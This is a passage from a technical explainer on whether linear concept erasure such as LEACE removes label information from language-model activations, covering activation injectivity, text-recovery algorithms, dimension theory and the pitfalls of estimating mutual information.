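The theorem puts no lower limit on the distance between two activations, so the distance could be positive but too small for a computer to register. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and Python code, and compared the last-token activations of about 5 billion pairs. They tested models from the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families as well as the four below, and found no collisions, defined as distances below 0.000001, at any layer. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts' activations.

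| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The separation between prompts grows with depth at least partly because the activations get longer, so the growth does not necessarily mean that later layers separate the prompts better. Von Strauss found that activations get longer from layer to layer in Llama and Qwen models, and that the separation stays roughly stable when divided by their average length.

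In a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest activations and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B, again without a collision. They also put each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages before the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The models always predicted "dog" as the next token, but the last-token activations differed from passage to passage. In Llama-3.1-8B's last layer, no two were closer than 6.2.

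These tests cover a tiny share of all possible prompts, so they support the theorem but can't confirm it for every prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the pairs of prompts with the closest activations were almost identical pieces of Python code that differed only in line breaks at the end. Both prompts in such a pair would have the same value for most labels that anyone would want to erase, so giving them the same activation would lose no information about those labels.

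### Recovering the text

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that turns activations back into text. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that activation. It then keeps this token fixed and repeats the search at each later position in turn. In the worst case it tries the whole vocabulary at every position, but it uses gradients to choose promising candidates first.

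SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, including ten made of random tokens. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried tokens in random order. It also recovered every token from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights compressed to 4 bits, after trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) mistakenly describes SIPIT as working from the last token's activation alone. By the theorem, that one activation determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery of the prompt from it to future work.

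Even with activations from every position, success in recovering the text depends on the method. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, searched for a continuous vector that reproduced each GPT-2 activation, then looked for the nearest tokens. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and twice as many search steps. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts it was tested on from the same source. The activations identified the text in every case, so the failures came from the search.

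The gap can be much wider. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the theorem from activations to a model's output probabilities, and uses it to show that, in theory, enough of a model's answers identify the hidden instruction it was following. In the experiments, the model was instructed to love a certain animal and answered with sequences of numbers. None of seven existing search methods named the animal in any of their 20 runs, while the paper's own method named it in 18 of 20.

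### Limits of the premise

Someone could build a network that produces the same activations for different prompts by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding vector. If "he" and "she" shared a vector, the activations would lose whatever the choice between them reveals about gender. Randomly initialised embeddings match exactly with probability zero, but preprocessing can also erase differences between prompts. A tokenizer that converts text to lower case merges "Polish" and "polish" before the network receives them, so $S$ has to stand for the sequence of tokens and not for the original text.

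The proof also relies on activation functions that are smooth in the real-analytic sense. ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with 0, isn't real-analytic. If the one-weight network outputs $\max(0, wx)$ instead of $\tanh(wx)$, the inputs 1 and 2 both give 0 for every negative $w$, so a weight drawn from a bell curve centred on zero merges them half the time. In a full transformer, the difference could survive by many other routes, so ReLU doesn't make collisions likely, but the theorem no longer rules them out. Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek, and found that all of them use real-analytic functions.

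A more basic problem is that computers store numbers with finite precision. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, and at 16 bits each it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so specifying one takes about 17 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible activations, and some of these prompts must have the same last-token activation. But nearly all prompts of that length are strings of random tokens that nobody will ever write, and mutual information depends only on prompts that occur.

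Coarser rounding can merge ordinary prompts too. When von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after running the model, rounding to 8 bits per coordinate caused no collisions in the sample, but 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Collisions are impossible if the rounding step is smaller than the smallest distance between any two activations, divided by $\sqrt{d}$. A model with compressed weights can still compute its activations at higher precision, and Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they compressed the weights of three models to 4 and 8 bits. The effect of low-precision arithmetic during training is harder to assess. As von Strauss notes, the guarantee that training preserves uniqueness assumes exact real-number updates and can fail if training rounds or clips them.

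The theorem doesn't cover BERT, whose positions exchange information in both directions, so the claim that BERT keeps all the information still depends on the uniqueness assumption. Nikolaou and colleagues also leave the question unresolved for image models. The number of digital images is finite, like the number of prompts, but that alone doesn't prove that a network gives different images different activations.

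In a decoder-only model, how much label information an activation carries also depends on its position. Suppose the only two inputs are "The film was superb" and "The film was dull", equally common, and the label is whether the review is positive. At the word "was", the model has processed the same three words in both cases, so the activation is the same and carries 0 bits about the label. At the last word it carries 1 bit. In general, an activation at position $t$ can carry no more information than the first $t$ tokens do. Pimentel and colleagues' uniqueness assumption therefore fails for single positions in such a model, because any two texts that begin with the same word share their first activation. The whole sequence of activations, or the activation at the last token, still identifies the text.

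Finally, the text may not fully determine the label. Activations can't carry more information about the label than the text does, so the most they can carry is $I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$, rather than $H(Z)$. Take biographies without names or pronouns, written about equally many women and men, and suppose that the more likely gender given any one text has probability 0.8. Gender has 1 bit of entropy, and about 0.722 bits remain once the text is known, so even activations that preserve everything in the text carry only about 0.278 bits about gender.

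This calculation is for the whole population the biographies come from, where the same text could describe a woman or a man. If inputs are instead drawn from a fixed dataset with no repeated texts, each text has only one recorded label, so $H(Z \mid S)$ is zero and the ceiling is $H(Z)$, even if the labels were assigned at random.

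## Why deleting one direction still leaves activations distinct

If a network maps every text to a different activation, an eraser can remove information about the label only by merging some of those activations. For a two-valued label, LEACE deletes a single direction, so two activations merge only if their difference is parallel to that direction. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, this is extremely unlikely. It is easy to prove this for a direction picked at random, but harder for LEACE because it computes its direction from the activations.

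### Counting the directions that merge something

Deleting a direction merges two distinct activations $x$ and $x'$ only if that direction is parallel to $x - x'$. $N$ activations have at most $N(N-1)/2$ of these difference directions, and deleting any other direction keeps them all distinct. In the plane, a direction is an angle between 0 and 180 degrees. For three activations, at most three angles would merge a pair, and a random angle has probability zero of equalling any of them. The same holds in higher dimensions, because a finite set of directions has no volume among all possible directions.

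This holds even for large numbers of texts. The 100,000 prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues compared form about 5 billion pairs, each with one difference direction. The $10^{90}$ possible 20-token prompts for Mistral-7B form about $10^{180}$ pairs. Both numbers are finite, so with probability one, a random direction matches none of the difference directions.

If the deleted direction is nearly parallel to the difference between two activations $x$ and $x'$, rounding could make them identical after the deletion. When $x - x'$ makes an angle $\varphi$ with the deleted direction, perpendicular projection multiplies the distance between $x$ and $x'$ by $\sin\varphi$. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction lies within $\varphi$ of a given line with probability at most $(\sin\varphi)^{d-1}$. For $d = 4096$, the probability that a particular pair moves more than 1% closer is therefore below $0.99^{4095}$,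 or about $10^{-18}$. Even with 5 billion pairs, the probability that this happens to any of them is less than one in 100 million. This fits a remark in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that high-rank orthogonal projections preserve the local structure of the activations.

Many of the difference directions can also be deleted without losing information about the label. Merging two activations loses none if the label has the same probabilities given either one. So if each activation belongs to only one class, information is lost only when activations from different classes merge.

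### A four-point example

Suppose class 0 consists of the points (0, 0) and (1, 2), class 1 consists of (3, 0.5) and (4, 1.5), and all four are equally likely. The class means are (0.5, 1) and (3.5, 1). The mean difference is $\delta = (3, 0)$, so an eraser has to delete the horizontal direction.

The six lines joining pairs of the four points have slopes 2, 1/6, 3/8, −3/4, −1/6 and 1. None is horizontal, so deleting $\delta$ leaves all four points distinct. The table shows where two erasers send each point.

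| Class | Activation | After perpendicular projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1.4, 0) |
| 0 | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (2.6, 2) |
| 1 | (3, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (1.7, 0.5) |
| 1 | (4, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) | (2.3, 1.5) |

Both erasers leave the second coordinate unchanged, although LEACE tilts the line on which the points land because the two coordinates are correlated. The second coordinate is 0 or 2 in class 0 and 0.5 or 1.5 in class 1. Its mean is 1 in both classes, so the erased points are linearly guarded. The four points are still distinct, so the mutual information is still 1 bit.

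Before erasure, a linear classifier could separate the classes perfectly by checking whether the first coordinate is above 2. After erasure, class 1 lies between the two points of class 0. A logistic classifier fitted to these points gives them all the same score, and He and colleagues note that its AUROC on the fitting data is then exactly 0.5. But checking whether the second coordinate is between 0.25 and 1.75 still identifies every label correctly.

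Deleting a direction that merges two points can remove more information and still fail to erase the concept linearly. If we delete the direction (3, 0.5), the points (0, 0) and (3, 0.5) merge. They have opposite labels and make up half the inputs, so the mutual information falls to 0.5 bits. But the class means still differ, and a linear classifier can use that difference.

### Inputs that vary continuously

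Counting pairs works for text because the number of prompts is finite. If we treat the input as continuous, as people often do with the brightness of a pixel or the loudness of a sound, the activations may form a curve or a surface. Counting then fails because there are infinitely many points and, usually, infinitely many difference directions. Deleting one direction still usually keeps distinct activations distinct.

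The relevant theorem comes from signal processing, where engineers want to reconstruct a signal from a few weighted sums of its coordinates. Alberti, Bölcskei and colleagues stated it without proof in *Lossless Linear Analog Compression* (2016), then gave the proof and a fuller theory in *Lossless Analog Compression* (2018).

The theorem needs a measure of how many degrees of freedom a random vector has. Let $N(\rho)$ be the smallest number of balls of radius $\rho$ that cover a bounded set. For a line segment, halving the radius roughly doubles the number of balls. For a filled square, it roughly quadruples the number. The Minkowski dimension is the exponent of this growth:

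$$\dim = \lim_{\rho \to 0} \frac{\log N(\rho)}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

If the ratio doesn't converge, the lower Minkowski dimension uses its lower limit. This dimension is 1 for the segment and 2 for the square, but it can be positive even for an infinite list of points. The set containing 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on has Minkowski dimension 1/2, because its points crowd together near 0. The modified version avoids this by cutting the set into countably many bounded pieces. It takes the largest dimension among the pieces (strictly, the least upper bound), for the cut that makes this number as small as possible. If we cut the list into single points, every piece has dimension 0, so the whole set has modified dimension 0.

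Finally, $K(X)$, which Alberti and colleagues call the description complexity, is the smallest value of this dimension (strictly, the greatest lower bound) over all sets that contain $X$ with probability one. It can be much smaller than the number of dimensions the data span. For example, a circle spans the plane, but a random point on it has $K(X) = 1$. Similarly, activations can vary in all 4,096 coordinates and still have few degrees of freedom.

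Alberti and colleagues prove that if

$$n > K(X),$$

then for almost every matrix $A$ with $n$ rows, some decoder recovers $X$ from $AX$ with zero probability of error. "Almost every" means that the exceptional matrices have no volume in the space of all matrices.

To apply this to erasure, suppose we delete one direction from a layer of width 4,096, so $n = 4095$. Almost every matrix with 4,095 rows sends exactly one line to zero. If an eraser and a matrix send the same line to zero, we can compute the output of each from the other's, as with projections. So if $K(X)$ is below 4,095, deleting almost any direction leaves the activation recoverable and its mutual information with every label unchanged.

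The input can also provide a bound on $K(X)$, because another result in the same paper is that a locally Lipschitz function cannot increase $K$. A function is locally Lipschitz if there is a limit to how much it stretches distances within any bounded region. The usual components of a neural network have this property, including ReLU, which the injectivity theorem for language models excludes. Suppose a network receives greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each image is 784 numbers, so $K(X)$ is at most 784 in every layer, however wide the layer is. This is far below the 4,095 dimensions that remain after we delete one direction from a layer of width 4,096. We could delete 3,311 random directions from that layer, leaving 785, and still recover the activation.

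Erasing a label with more than two values also removes few of the layer's dimensions. Erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from a layer of this width would still leave at least 4,079 dimensions.

### Why the condition is $n > K(X)$

For a fixed activation $x$, the differences between $x$ and the other activations form a shifted copy of the set of activations, so they have the same dimension, $K$. About $\rho^{-K}$ balls of radius $\rho$ cover the differences longer than some small cutoff. A random matrix with $n$ rows sends some point in a given ball to zero with probability at most a constant times $\rho^{n}$. Summed over all the balls, this bound is around $\rho^{\,n-K}$, which goes to zero as the balls shrink if $n$ is greater than $K$. The cutoff can be as small as we like, so the probability that a random matrix maps some other activation to the same point as $x$ is zero.

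This holds for each $x$ separately. Alberti and colleagues then average over both the activations and the matrices, and conclude that for almost every matrix, the set of activations it maps to the same output as another activation has probability zero.

Deleting a direction can still merge some distinct activations. The shadow of a bent wire on a wall is an example. The wire has $K = 1$ and the shadow keeps $n = 2$ coordinates, so the condition holds. The shadow may cross itself, and each crossing merges two points of the wire. But for almost every direction of the light, a random point on the wire has probability zero of landing on a crossing. If there are crossings, the eraser isn't one-to-one on the whole support, but the mutual information is unchanged because events with probability zero don't affect it.

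### Keeping a single number

A countable set has modified Minkowski dimension zero, so for text the condition becomes $n > 0$. Even one random weighted sum of the coordinates is enough to identify the activation.

A weighted sum with weight vector $w$ gives two activations the same value only if $w$ is perpendicular to their difference. For each pair, such vectors $w$ form a flat set one dimension smaller than the whole space, so they have no volume. Countably many such sets together have no volume either. A random $w$ therefore gives every activation a different value.

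Even an eraser that kept only one number per input could preserve all the information the text contains about the label. A random projection would produce such a number, at least in exact arithmetic.

When a computer stores each coordinate as a 16-bit number, deleting one of 4,096 dimensions still leaves 65,520 bits across the other 4,095. If only one coordinate remained, it could take at most 65,536 values, too few to give each of 100,000 prompts a different one.

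### When deletion must merge activations

The converse, that fewer than $s$ numbers are not enough to recover activations with $s$ degrees of freedom, can fail even for smooth surfaces. Alberti and colleagues construct a set of area 1/4 in the plane and an infinitely differentiable function that takes a different value at every point of the set. Plotting the function as a height above the plane gives a two-dimensional set in three-dimensional space, and the height alone identifies each point.

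The converse holds for activations produced by real-analytic functions, the class that also appears in the proof of injectivity. Suppose such a function has $s$ inputs, the inputs have a density, and the function preserves all $s$ dimensions near at least one point. Then after any linear map to fewer than $s$ dimensions, every decoder is wrong with probability one. In the example with 784 pixels, if the network has real-analytic components and meets this condition, recovery requires keeping at least 784 of the 4,096 dimensions. The theory leaves open whether exactly 784 would be enough.

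Counting input numbers gives no useful bound when there are more of them than the layer has dimensions. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, far more than the 4,096 dimensions of a layer of that width. If small independent variations in the pixels can move the activation in all 4,096 dimensions, the activations have a density and $K(X) = 4096$. Deleting any direction then makes the original activation unrecoverable. Random noise in the camera's sensor counts against the argument that natural images have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels.

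Even in that case, the label information can survive, as in the earlier example with $X_1 = Z + N$.

### A direction computed from the data

The argument so far assumes that the deleted direction is random. LEACE's direction isn't, so it could be one of the rare directions whose deletion merges distinct activations. For example, when each class has only one activation, the mean difference is always the only direction whose deletion merges them.

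Fitting the eraser on a random sample of inputs doesn't solve the problem. The fitted direction varies with the sample, but a finite set of texts has only finitely many samples of a given size. So there are only finitely many possible directions, and in principle they could all be bad.

Two activations $x_i$ and $x_j$ can merge only if $x_i - x_j$ is a multiple of $\delta$. This gives $d$ equations with one unknown, the multiple, so $d - 1$ conditions remain. In the plane there is only one condition, and it's easy to meet on purpose. If we move the class 1 points in the four-point example to (3, 0) and (4, 2), the mean difference is still (3, 0), but deleting it merges each class 0 point with a class 1 point and reduces the mutual information to 0. In a layer of width 4,096, even one merger would require 4,095 conditions to hold at once.

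This would be enough to show that three or more activations almost always stay distinct if we could move each one independently. Moving a third activation slightly would change $\delta$ without changing $x_i - x_j$, so almost any small movement would break the coincidence. But a network's activations all depend on the same weights, so we can't move one without affecting the others, and the argument has to be about the weights instead.

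What follows is a derivation of this reference in outline, not a published theorem. Fix a finite set of prompts, each with one label and a positive probability. Write $x_k(\theta)$ for the activation of prompt $k$ in a network with parameters $\theta$. The mean difference is a weighted sum of these activations,

$$\delta(\theta) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, x_k(\theta),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the probability of prompt $k$ in class 1 minus its probability in class 0. None of these weights is zero. For two prompts $i$ and $j$, define

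$$G(\theta) = \|x_i - x_j\|^2\,\|\delta\|^2 - \big((x_i - x_j)\cdot\delta\big)^2.$$

$G$ is zero exactly when $x_i - x_j$ and $\delta$ are parallel or one of them is zero. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the activations are real-analytic in the parameters, so $G$ is too. As in their proof, one parameter setting where $G \neq 0$ then shows that $G$ is zero only on a set of parameter settings with no volume.

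To find such a setting, look at the feed-forward layer just before the activation. Choose the earlier parameters so that every prompt gives this layer a different input vector $h_k$. In a simple version without normalisation, the layer computes

$$x_k = h_k + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_k + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. Each hidden unit thus computes $\sigma(w\cdot h_k + b)$, with its own $w$ and $b$. We are free to choose $W_2$, and we can make it large enough for its contribution to dominate. So we only need two hidden units for which the values that make up $x_i - x_j$ and those that make up $\delta$ are not in the same proportion.

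Suppose no such units exist. Then there are fixed numbers $c_k$, not all zero, with

$$\sum_k c_k\,\sigma(w\cdot h_k + b) = 0 \quad\text{for every } w \text{ and } b.$$

We can choose $w$ so that the numbers $t_k = w\cdot h_k$ are all different, and replace $w$ by $aw$. Differentiating $r$ times with respect to $a$ and setting $a = 0$ gives $\sigma^{(r)}(b)\sum_k c_k t_k^r = 0$. If $\sigma$ isn't a polynomial, none of its derivatives is zero everywhere, so $\sum_k c_k t_k^r = 0$ for every $r$. Because the $t_k$ are all different, every $c_k$ must be zero, which is a contradiction.

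The numbers $c_k$ come from comparing the weights in $x_i - x_j$, which involves two prompts, with the weights in $\delta$, which involves all of them. With at least three prompts, the two sets of weights can't be proportional, so some $c_k$ is nonzero and the argument works. With only one prompt in each class, the weights are proportional, so all the $c_k$ can be zero and the argument correctly fails.

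So for each pair of prompts, the parameters that make their activations merge have zero volume. There are finitely many pairs, and under the conditions of Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, the weights still have a probability density after gradient descent. Deleting the mean difference after training therefore merges no prompts, with probability one. This holds even if an adversary chooses the labels after seeing the activations, because a finite set of prompts has only finitely many labellings.

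The sketch assumes exact arithmetic and an eraser at one layer. It leaves out normalisation and the gated feed-forward layers of models such as Llama, which would need a slightly different construction. Like the injectivity theorem, it gives no minimum distance between two erased activations.

### Published results that come close

The nearest published theorem, in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* by Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, is about steering. A common steering vector is the difference between the mean activations of two sets of prompts. LEACE deletes this same direction, and in both uses it depends on the weights in the same way. The paper proves that adding this vector to one prompt's activations almost surely doesn't reproduce an activation of any other prompt.

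Their proof also uses a real-analytic function and a specially constructed network. It assumes that each set contains at least two prompts, that some prompts in the two sets differ in length, and that the prompts within a set don't all have the same token at any position. (Prompts that all begin with the same start-of-text marker violate the last assumption as stated.)

The theorem concerns a fixed multiple of the steering vector, but an eraser moves each activation by a different amount. It merges two activations if they differ by any multiple of $\delta$. Each multiple has probability zero of causing a collision, but there are uncountably many, so the probability that at least one does can be positive. The derivation above handles this by testing whether two vectors are parallel rather than equal.

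Mishra and colleagues also ran experiments on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They gave the steered activations of 20 prompts to SIPIT, the algorithm that recovers text from activations. SIPIT recovered the prompts from unedited activations but failed at the first token when given steered ones. In most cases, the tokens with the closest activations still made up the original prompt. So steering moved the activations away from those of any prompt the algorithm could find, but not close to those of a different prompt.

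No published collision test appears to cover erased activations. Nikolaou and colleagues tested unedited activations and models with compressed weights, and von Strauss tested rounded activations. A test after erasure would take little more work than these did. One would apply the eraser to the stored activations and find the smallest distance between the activations of two prompts with different labels. If $m$ is the smallest distance between any two erased activations, von Strauss's results also show that further errors can't merge any two of them if each moves by less than $m/2$, though slightly larger errors can.

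Activations from opposite classes differ by $\delta$ on average, so their differences tend to point towards the deleted direction more than chance would suggest. That is a reason to run this test instead of relying on the figures for random directions. A rough calculation suggests that this tendency has only a small effect on distances. Suppose each class varies independently with standard deviation 1 in all 4,096 coordinates, and the class means are 10 apart, enough for a linear classifier to make almost no errors. Two activations from opposite classes are then typically about 91.1 apart before the deletion and 90.5 after it. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the true figures could be quite different.

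### A decoder that may be impossible to run

Alberti and colleagues state that they prove a decoder exists but do not consider how much computation it would take. Their decoder takes the compressed vector and returns a possible activation consistent with it. For text, this could mean running the network on every possible prompt, erasing each activation, and looking for a match, which nobody could do.

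Someone who has the model, the eraser and the erased activations at every position may have a shortcut. They could search token by token, as SIPIT does, but apply the eraser to each candidate's activation before comparing it with the observed one. This would need at most one pass through the vocabulary per position if the erased activations of different candidates are far enough apart.

Someone who has only the activations and some labels must learn the relationship between them from examples, which is harder. *LEACE* mentions the possibility that activations contain the label in encrypted form. The mutual information would then be high, but under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no feasible algorithm could extract the label.

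## When mutual information falls, and when only its estimate does

Text activations keep their label information after a linear erasure because there are finitely many texts, and deleting one direction almost never makes two of their activations identical. If each class instead has a continuous distribution over the space, every deletion merges activations. How much label information this loses depends on the shapes of the distributions, and it can be all of it. Researchers often model activations as continuous and estimate mutual information from samples. A reported fall in mutual information may therefore apply to the modelled distribution and not to the one the network produces, or it may come from the estimator alone.

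### Gaussian classes lose everything

Suppose the activations in each class have a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to $d$ dimensions. The class means are $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, and both classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma_w$, where the subscript stands for "within a class". A linear map turns one Gaussian into another, so after an eraser $r(x) = Px + b$ the activations in class $i$ have the distribution

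$$r(X) \mid Z=i \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\big(P\mu_i + b,\; P\Sigma_w P^{\top}\big).$$

Both classes have the same covariance, and their means differ by $P\delta$, which is zero for every successful linear eraser. A mean and a covariance specify a Gaussian, so the two classes now have the same distribution. This is the condition *MUtE* sets for independence, so the mutual information is zero.

This proof works for any number of dimensions, any class proportions and any successful linear eraser.

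Bayes' rule shows why nothing is left. If $p$ is the probability of class 1, the log odds given an activation $x$ are

$$\ln\frac{P(Z=1 \mid x)}{P(Z=0 \mid x)} = \delta^{\top}\Sigma_w^{-1}\Big(x - \frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\Big) + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An activation thus carries information about the label only through one weighted sum of its coordinates, $\delta^{\top}\Sigma_w^{-1}x$, and a linear classifier can do as well as any other. LEACE makes the sum $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$ constant, where $\Sigma$ is the overall covariance. The two sums are proportional because $\Sigma = \Sigma_w + p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^{\top}$, so LEACE fixes the only sum that carried information about the label.

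How much information this removes depends on the distance between the means relative to the spread within a class. Take a coordinate with mean −1 in class 0, mean 1 in class 1 and variance 1 in both, and let the classes be equally common. The log odds are then $2x$. By symmetry, we can average over class 1 alone, and numerical integration gives

$$I(X;Z) = 1 - E\big[\log_2(1+e^{-2X}) \mid Z=1\big] \approx 0.486 \text{ bits}.$$

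For the two bell curves from the earlier example with two million texts, the best classifier guesses from the sign of the coordinate and is right 84% of the time. We add a second coordinate of independent noise so that something remains after erasure. LEACE deletes the first coordinate. Because the second has the same distribution in both classes, the mutual information falls from 0.486 bits to 0.

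Erasure can remove mutual information while barely changing the distances between activations. In the last section's rough calculation, it reduced the typical distance between activations from opposite classes by less than 1%. If those classes are Gaussian, the same erasure reduces the mutual information from almost exactly 1 bit to 0.

If the classes have different covariances, some information survives because the spread of the activations still depends on the label. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* mentions a 2024 method that equalises the classes' variances as well as their means. Matching the means and full covariance matrices would make the activations independent of the label if the classes were Gaussian, but might not for other distributions.

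### A partial loss

In one intermediate case, the two classes are equally common and the first coordinate equals the label. The second coordinate is uniform on [−1, 1] in class 0 and on [−3, 3] in class 1. Before erasure, the first coordinate determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

The second coordinate has mean 0 in both classes, so the mean difference is (1, 0). The two coordinates are also uncorrelated, so LEACE replaces the first with its overall mean, ½, and leaves the second unchanged. Only the second coordinate can now carry information about the class.

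- One third of all inputs have a second coordinate outside [−1, 1]. They must belong to class 1, so no uncertainty remains.
- The other two thirds lie inside [−1, 1]. There the density is 1/2 in class 0 and 1/6 in class 1, so class 0 is three times as likely. The remaining entropy is 0.811 bits.

The average remaining uncertainty is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.811 \approx 0.541$ bits, which leaves a mutual information of 0.459 bits. The erasure removed a little over half of the original bit.

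A linear eraser can leave any fraction of the original bit, depending on the value of $a$ when the wider interval is $[-a, a]$. At $a = 1$, the classes have the same distribution after erasure, so no information survives. About 0.31 bits survive at $a = 2$ and about 0.76 bits at $a = 10$, and the amount approaches 1 bit as $a$ grows.

| Example | Bits before erasure | Bits after erasure | Accuracy of the best possible predictor afterwards |
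|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian classes with means ±1 and variance 1 | 0.486 | 0 | 50% |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] and on [−3, 3] | 1 | 0.459 | 83% |
| The four points from the last section | 1 | 1 | 100% |

In all three examples, the class means are equal after erasure, so all three sets are linearly guarded. A logistic classifier fitted to any of them gives every input the same score. We therefore can't tell from its failure which row of the table applies.

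### A sample is not its population

If we draw 1,000 activations from each of the two Gaussian classes in the first row and delete the first coordinate, we are left with 2,000 labeled numbers from a single bell curve. With probability one, all the numbers are different.

Suppose we treat this list as the whole population and give each entry a probability of 1/2,000, which statisticians call the empirical distribution. Each number occurs once, with one label, so the number determines the label and the mutual information equals the label's full entropy, 1 bit. It was also 1 bit before the erasure. In the actual population, the erasure reduces the mutual information from 0.486 bits to 0.

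Only a lookup table can use this extra bit. Someone who has the list can find any of the 2,000 numbers in it and read off the label. A new draw from the population won't be in the list, and the label of the closest entry predicts the new draw's label no better than a coin flip, because the remaining coordinate is independent of the label.

For text, the finite set of activations is the population itself, so deleting one direction leaves the population mutual information unchanged. Under a Gaussian fitted to the same activations, the deletion would remove all of it. Both calculations are correct, but they apply to different distributions. The Gaussian describes roughly where the activations are but not which text each one belongs to.

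Text also differs from the Gaussian sample because its labels follow patterns. A previously unseen biography that says "she" is probably about a woman. A predictor that could recover the text from the erased activation could then infer the label from the pronoun, without a table of recorded labels. So part of the surviving information can apply to new texts, although it may be very hard to extract. The rest may be as accidental as the labels in the Gaussian sample.

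The proof for Gaussian classes also assumes that the eraser uses the population means, but in practice people estimate them from a sample. Suppose the classes have standard deviation 1 in all 4,096 coordinates and means 2 apart, and we estimate the mean difference from 1,000 activations per class. The true difference has a squared length of 4. The estimation errors in the 4,095 directions perpendicular to it add up to a squared length of about 8.2, so the estimated direction is mostly noise. A perpendicular projection that removes this direction makes the sample means equal. But in the population, about 0.37 of the original 0.486 bits of mutual information remain, and the best linear classifier's accuracy falls only from 84% to 79%. With 100,000 activations per class, about 0.014 bits remain and the accuracy is 56%.

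### What a finite dataset cannot settle

We could answer the question if we knew the population value. But if all the activations in a sample are different, we can't determine from the sample whether that value is 0 bits or 1 bit without further assumptions.

Suppose there are a trillion equally likely texts, and coin flips decide their labels. If each text gets one flip and keeps that label permanently, the text determines the label, and their mutual information is 1 bit. If a text gets a new flip each time it occurs, the mutual information is 0. A sample of 100,000 texts contains about 5 billion pairs, so the chance that any text occurs twice is about 1 in 200. Unless a text repeats, the data look the same in both cases.

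A theorem in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) makes this precise for smooth distributions. It covers confidence intervals for the probability of a two-valued label given the features. The intervals must be valid for every possible distribution, with no assumption that similar inputs have similar labels. If no single feature vector has positive probability, such an interval must also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, at least as often as it is guaranteed to contain the label's probability. Even if the true probability is 0.5 everywhere, so that the features carry no information about the label, the bound implies that a 90% interval has an average length of at least 0.9, out of a possible 1. More data doesn't help, because the bound doesn't depend on the sample size.

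Text activations do have positive probability, so that theorem doesn't cover them directly. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) extends the analysis to discrete features. With $M$ equally likely values and a sample of size $n$, the average length of the interval has a constant lower bound when $M$ is much larger than $n^2$, and can shrink towards zero only when $M$ is much smaller. The threshold is $n^2$ because a sample of size $n$ has about $n^2/2$ pairs, and it takes repeated values to distinguish the two worlds. Texts aren't equally likely, but a dataset of biographies or reviews has few exact repeats, so it is close to the case where $M$ is much larger than $n^2$.

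To get a useful estimate from such data, a researcher has to assume something about how labels vary, usually that nearby activations have similar label probabilities. That assumption depends on the distances between activations, but mutual information doesn't, so changing the distances can change the estimate even when mutual information stays the same.

### Rounding, binning and added noise

A common way to make estimation possible is to bin the activations, which divides each coordinate's range into intervals and treats activations in the same cell as equal. If $Q$ is the function that assigns cells, this estimates $I(Q(X);Z)$. Another is to add random noise $N$ to each activation and estimate $I(X+N;Z)$. By the data processing inequality, neither quantity can exceed $I(X;Z)$, but both can be much smaller, and both depend on the scale of the activations.

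The Gaussian example also shows how noise does this. Let the activation be −1 in class 0 and 1 in class 1, with the classes equally common. The true mutual information is 1 bit. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 turns the two points into the two bell curves from before, so the noisy version carries 0.486 bits. Other noise levels give other values:

| Standard deviation of the noise | $I(X+N;Z)$ in bits |
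|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.16 |

If we keep the standard deviation of the noise at 1 and shrink the activations by a factor of 100, the noisy version carries only about 0.00007 bits. The shrunken activations still carry the full bit before noise is added, because the shrinking is invertible.

*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) describes the same effect for bins, where widening them by some factor is equivalent to shrinking the activations by that factor. It also illustrates both extremes of bin width with 512 data points in four equally common classes. If the bins are wider than the gaps between classes, nearly all the points share a cell and the estimate is close to zero. If the bins are very small, nearly every point has its own cell and the estimate is close to 2 bits, the full entropy of the label. Shuffling the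 labels would then give the same estimate, so it can't show that the activations are related to the label.

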